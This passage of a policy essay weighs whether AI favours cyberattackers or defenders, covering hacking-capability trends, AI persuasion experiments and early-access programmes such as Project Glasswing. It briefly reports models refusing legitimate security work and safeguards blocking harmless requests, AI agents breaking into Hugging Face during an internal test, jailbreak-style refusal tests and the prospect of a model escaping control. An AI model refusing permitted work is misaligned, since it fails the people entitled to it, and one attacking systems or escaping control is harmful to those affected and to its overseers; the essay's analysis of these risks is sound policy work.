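Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI to help with cyberattacks, according to AI company analyses cited by Bengio and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute tests models' hacking abilities with a range of tasks, some on simulated networks. By spring 2026 the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute also estimated that a broader measure, the length of software task a model completes 80% of the time, was doubling about every four months. A simulated network may have nobody monitoring it, so these results are a better guide to the danger for a small clinic than for a bank.

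Attackers benefit from AI first because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, test it and get every user to install it. AI can help both sides find flaws faster, and it is starting to help write patches. It does much less for a hospital that can't switch off a scanner during the day to install a patch, or whose equipment is so old that nobody writes patches for it any more.

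In March 2017 Microsoft published a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later a worm called WannaCry used that flaw to lock computers around the world, and disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England. The hospitals were exposed because they hadn't installed the patch. Schools, small councils and local water companies are in much the same position, with few technical staff and a lot of old equipment.

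By most accounts, the worm relied on an attack that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. Tools that find software flaws help attackers as well as defenders, but developers can use them first, before they release a program and attackers can see it.

Backups, alarms and practised procedures for running a ward on paper are already available. They are not also useful to attackers, and they still help when an attacker has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. A hospital that can restore its records in a day is likely to suffer less from an attack, however good the next model is at breaking in.

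Whether repairs arrive in time depends on how often new models appear and how quickly organisations install the repairs. Suppose a new model comes out every four months and finds flaws that earlier ones missed. Attackers and defenders get it on the same day, and developers publish repairs at once. An organisation that installs repairs within two weeks is then exposed for about an eighth of the time, and one that takes three months is exposed for three quarters of it. If models start arriving every two months, the slower organisation is always exposed, even though it installs repairs as quickly as before.

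This cycle ends if new models stop finding important flaws, as Buterin expects. He is probably right about small, stable programs that somebody has a reason to maintain. His case is weaker for other software, because he also expects people to write much more code as programming gets cheaper. If AI cut the number of flaws per thousand lines by three-quarters and people wrote five times as much code, the total number of flaws would rise by 25 per cent.

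Defenders also need tools about as good as the attackers'. Suppose an attacker's model finds 40 flaws in a program. If the developer has already run the same model and fixed what it found, all 40 are gone. If the developer used an older model that found only 30 of them, the attacker can still exploit the other 10. Early access to new models is therefore very valuable to defenders.

Hardware will take longer. Buterin wants people to be able to check chips as well as programs, through efforts such as the IRIS project and factories where each step can be verified. A flaw in a chip often can't be fixed with a download, so these improvements would arrive only as fast as people replaced their machines. He notes that much of the same technology would also help governments verify a treaty limiting advanced AI hardware.

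The balance between attack and defence could plausibly move towards defence within a few years for the best-run organisations. For slow ones it is probably moving towards attack now, and a country depends on both. A government that sees this will expect its most dangerous years to come soon, and will find it hard to ease off in the capability race during them.

A rival government could see some of the improvement in a country's software security, because it can read published patches and check any public proof that an open-source program is correct. But it can't easily tell whether hospitals have installed the patches. It could scan their networks from outside, though that would look like preparation for an attack. It also can't see the flaws that the country's spies have found and kept secret. A rival that noticed American software getting safer might conclude that American hackers had got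 better at finding flaws, and it would probably be right.

### Persuasion, where defences are weakest

AI can already persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

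| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, against a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

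The AI was more persuasive mostly because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims was a better predictor of how much people's views changed than the number of accurate claims, and people's sense of having been lied to was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

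These results don't show that AI can talk a population into anything. The participants were paid to read long messages from a stranger, which most people avoid doing. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, although the human persuaders' effect had disappeared altogether by then. If a campaign got a tenth of a country's people into such conversations, the national average would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points some months later. A well-timed shift of that size could decide a close vote, but it wouldn't give a rival control of the country.

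For now, people's short attention spans protect them better than any purpose-built defence. Labels are the most obvious such defence, but earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that marking a message as AI-generated made it less persuasive. Fact-checking notes on social media are attached to public posts, so they can't follow a private conversation. Even if they could, a volunteer who needs an hour to check one claim couldn't keep up with 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

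Slowing the AI down worked completely in the experiment. A messaging platform could copy that by limiting how fast and how much automated accounts may write. But it would have to identify those accounts first, and a foreign propaganda office could run thousands of them at human speed, each as persuasive as a coached debater. Checking who is behind each account would do more, because it could keep AIs from reaching people at all.

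The persuasion results offer some indirect support for Buterin's idea of a personal AI loyal to its user, because it could check claims as fast as the other side made them. But none of the four experiments gave anyone an assistant, and Taiwan's Message Checker does something much simpler. People would also have to trust the assistant's maker. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that whoever builds the most persuasive systems could gain influence by choosing which positions a model will argue for, and a personal assistant would give its maker that kind of influence.

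A deeper reason informational defences lag is that deception is hard to distinguish from learning. Doctors can count infections to see whether a vaccine works, and engineers can show that an attack no longer gets in, but nobody can tell whether a citizen has learned something or been deceived without first judging whether the claims were true. Any defence strong enough to stop AI from persuading people would also stop them learning from it, and the most reliable ways to do that are censors' methods. Democracies are rightly reluctant to use these, which leaves them with the tools that have the least evidence that they work.

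In informational defence, the balance is moving towards attackers, though more slowly than the headline results suggest. A rival government could see that a country had distributed a fact-checking app or blocked foreign websites, but not whether its people had become harder to fool. To test that directly, the rival would have to run an influence campaign against them.

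## Whether defenders need frontier models

Attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to repair it everywhere. A developer can offset some of this disadvantage by giving defenders a new model before anyone else gets it. Only a developer whose model is better than anything publicly available can offer this head start, so the need to protect hospitals and power grids is an argument for staying near the front of the race.

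On this argument, several companies will soon reach any given dangerous capability, and later so will anyone who can download a model. A careful developer that gets there first can help the world prepare, while a careless one would release its model immediately. Careful developers should therefore move fast enough to get there first.

Anthropic relied on the first part of this reasoning in April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. Anthropic didn't conclude that companies should race, but a company that thinks it can protect everyone by being first has a strong reason not to slow down. If the whole argument is right, resilience can't do much to calm the race, because it requires somebody to keep racing.

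### How long the head start lasts

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why a head start must end. Training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, but matching last year's best model gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

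Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. Under Bernardi and colleagues' definitions, the repairs defenders make during the buffer are adaptation, but keeping a model private is not, because it changes how far the capability has spread.

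Researchers estimate the length of the buffer by taking a new open-weight model, finding the closed model that first did equally well, and measuring the time between their release dates. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on 70 short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, makes similar comparisons using an index of general ability.

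| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The October 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and is for GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the lag is growing again.

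Others think the lag is longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, also trailed those American models by a wide margin when CAISI and its British counterpart tested it together.

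These judgements are compatible with a lag of several months, because the newest closed models had just made an unusually large jump. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

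Open-weight models also make attacks cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. Developers of open-weight models can't watch for misuse or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

Toner suggests that companies could lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer, or researchers could do so by getting better at forecasting which capabilities are coming. Better forecasting weakens the case for racing, because a water company can start preparing for a model before anyone builds it. Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known germs had already begun, because companies' own tests showed their models getting close to that ability.

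### Who got the models first

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme admits more organisations but gives them different levels of access. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* describes a Blue level for common defensive work and a Red level, with specialised models, for more sensitive work. Applicants must provide extra personal information. Ordinary models had been refusing many legitimate requests from security staff, so in August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber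 defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Defenders can also benefit without using the model themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement in which security firms such as CrowdStrike use the models to protect customers who don't have direct access. A small hospital that couldn't run such a model safely might get some protection this way, if it can afford the security firm.

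Fortune (2026) reports that the small group of testers with full access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

### What they found and what stayed broken

After a month, Glasswing's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Partners mostly own the code they scan, so they can repair it themselves.

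Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, was harder. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published these figures for serious flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Still rated high or critical after checking | 1,094 |
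| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

Anthropic gave some good reasons for the last number. Most maintainers were still within the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. But maintainers were overloaded, and several asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Counting flaws of every severity, Anthropic had reported 1,596 to 281 projects and could confirm 97 patches, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

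The number of fixes was still low in about September, when the 90 days had passed for the early reports. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic had entered 2,736 in its public ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but even Anthropic's higher figure is under 2 per cent of the findings.

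Garrity also found that the model overrated the danger of flaws. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Accurate ratings matter because maintainers can't fix everything. If volunteers have time for 100 repairs a month, a model that raises the number of known flaws from 500 to 5,000 doesn't get more of them fixed. It can help the volunteers choose the most dangerous 100, but only if it can identify them.

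In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to check. Mozilla's figures are some evidence that it was better, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

Anthropic sells a tool that scans a company's own code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than 20 times as many as the open-source maintainers were known to have patched by the same date. This is weak evidence about the two models, because a company can repair its own code without waiting for a volunteer. But it suggests that who does the repairs currently matters more than which model finds the flaws.

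OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports much larger numbers. Its scanning tool had covered more than 30,000 codebases since March. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI's software judged another 500,000 fixed. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked these totals, which include findings of every kind. OpenAI told most defenders to start with ordinary GPT-5.5 under its trusted-access scheme instead of the specialised version.

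OpenAI also pays researchers to help open-source projects through Patch the Planet. The researchers check each reported flaw and proposed repair before a maintainer sees it. In the first five days they found hundreds of issues and completed dozens of patches. Under 2 per cent of Anthropic's findings were known to be fixed after nearly five months, so the next dollar looks better spent on people to deal with the reports than on finding more flaws.

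A published fix can help attackers until users receive it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker therefore doesn't need a frontier model to benefit from what a frontier model has found. Mozilla could shorten this exposure without AI by sending out updates sooner after publishing a fix.

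### Why the companies widened access

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said it was releasing a powerful model because the world's software had become safer, so their announcements are not direct evidence of risk compensation.

In May, Anthropic said it was holding back Mythos-class models because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On 2 June it said it still hadn't developed such safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, and said its safeguards were robust enough for general release. Anthropic deliberately made them stricter than it would like, so they sometimes block harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

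Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic finished its tests that week or lowered its standard. But it can't have been waiting for the open-source repairs, because maintainers had patched about 6 per cent of the flaws reported to them as of the last count published before the release.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) likewise bases its case for release on the model's refusals, filters and monitoring. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls helping defenders a central pillar of its approach to safety, but it did not set a number of repairs that had to be made before release.

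This is mildly reassuring about risk compensation, but it weakens the argument for staying ahead, which assumes that a careful leader will use its lead to wait while others prepare. Anthropic waited about nine weeks between launching Glasswing and releasing Fable 5, and it didn't base the end of the wait on the state of the world's software. Its safeguards may have given defenders more time, but only as long as nobody got around them.

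### Defences that need no new model

Toner's list of ways to use the buffer is mostly ordinary public work. She suggests teaching infrastructure companies about the attacks they are likely to face, planning for recovery after a major cyberattack, watching for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and screening DNA orders. She adds that she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and that her list is only a sketch.

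Anthropic gives network defenders similar advice. It recommends secure default settings, a second check at login, and good records of network activity. It says that this advice isn't new and that these steps help even when a patch arrives late.

Much of the world's older software is written in languages such as C, which let a faulty program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. Attackers have exploited such mistakes for decades. Languages such as Rust prevent most of them before the program runs. Anthropic suggests using Mythos Preview to translate old programs into such languages, and a stronger model would probably make fewer errors. But programmers were translating them by hand before these models existed, and the owner still has to test the new version and switch to it.

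The table gives a rough judgement of how much each defence depends on the newest model.

| Defence | Help from the newest model | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws that new models can exploit | Large, until others match it | Access to the model |
| Writing and installing repairs | Some | Maintainers' time, slow updates |
| Moving old programs to safer languages | Some | Cost and testing |
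| Backups, secure logins, practice without computers | None | Staff and money |
| Screening DNA orders | Little now, perhaps more later | Suppliers that don't screen |
| Cleaner indoor air | None | Installation |
| Designing vaccines for new germs | Possibly large | Trials and factories |

Only the first defence clearly depends on frontier models, though vaccine design might come to depend on them too. The obstacles to the others are mostly money, staff and law. A small council with nobody to install updates, for example, gains very little from a model that is better at finding flaws. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and small public agencies, and to extend rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products.

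Defenders can also do useful work with models well behind the frontier. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Cisco has released open-weight models that look for flaws in code. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His point counts against relying on any AI tool, new or old, at hospitals that are slow to act on its findings.

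### Using existing AI for defence

Developers could do more for defence without training stronger models. A company's chips and models have limited capacity, which the company divides among customers, research on the next model, and other uses. One proposal is that companies pledge a substantial share of this capacity to defence, including repairing software and research on controlling AI.

Suppose a company can run 100,000 AI engineers at once and has 40,000 of them working on the next model. If it moves 10,000 of those to repairing open-source software, repairs speed up, but the next model comes later and the race slows. The company might instead take the 10,000 from work for paying customers, which would cost it money but leave the race as fast as before.

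A company that commits a share of its AI labour to defence alone loses ground or revenue to its rivals, so it has a reason to promise little or abandon its promise. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, and it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Its $1 billion for Daybreak is a larger commitment to outside defenders than most companies have made, but a fixed sum doesn't require OpenAI to put less into its next model. A joint commitment by several companies to spend a share of their AI labour on defence, which outsiders could check, would have a better chance of slowing the race.

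### Whose lead matters

The argument for staying ahead assumes that going faster gives defenders more time. Suppose an open-weight model that can attack water companies will appear in month 24 whatever anyone else does. A careful developer that reaches the same capability in month 18 can give defenders six months, or nine if it speeds up and gets there in month 15.

Now suppose open-weight developers always match the leader six months later, because they copy its methods and train on its model's answers. If the leader races and reaches a capability in month 15, the open-weight model appears in month 21. Defenders still have six months with the frontier model, but water companies have three fewer months to train staff and replace old equipment.

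The evidence favours the view that followers' progress depends on the leaders'. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shortened while the best models were improving quickly, which is hard to explain if followers were advancing independently. But copying probably works less well for the hardest skills, where Kimi K3 was furthest behind, so a leader that speeds up may gain its defenders a little time.

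The argument also gives no reason for one careful company to beat another. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month, and AISI counted both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Both companies offered defenders early access, so if either had been three months slower, defenders could have used the other's model. Defenders need some careful developer to stay ahead of the models that criminals can use.

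This gives careful companies some room to slow down together. But if every closed developer stopped for six months while open-weight developers carried on, the lag between closed and open-weight models could disappear, and defenders would get the next dangerous capability at the same time as everyone else. A slowdown that doesn't weaken defence therefore has to include the makers of the best open-weight models, several of which are Chinese.

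Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, because society has time to adapt to such threats. It would not have that time if a model escaped its developer's control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so the danger arose at the company that had developed the capability. The first company to develop a capability would be the first to face that danger, and defenders would have to rely on what they had already built.

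Governments without early access to frontier models have good reason to want their own. OpenAI lists partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and European Union bodies, all of them American allies or their institutions. Chinese hospitals would benefit when volunteers repaired open-source software the hospitals used, but American companies and officials would still have months with a powerful hacking model before Chinese defenders had anything equal to it.

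Even allies can't be sure of keeping access to frontier models. Anthropic has reported a US export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted users. A country that had built its defences around either model would have had to find a replacement.

Security firms that keep control of the model could in principle serve hospitals in rival countries too. But scanning a hospital reveals its weaknesses, so an American firm that scanned a Chinese hospital would learn how to attack it. Chinese officials would almost certainly prefer GLM-5.3, which a hospital can run on its own machines without sharing the results.
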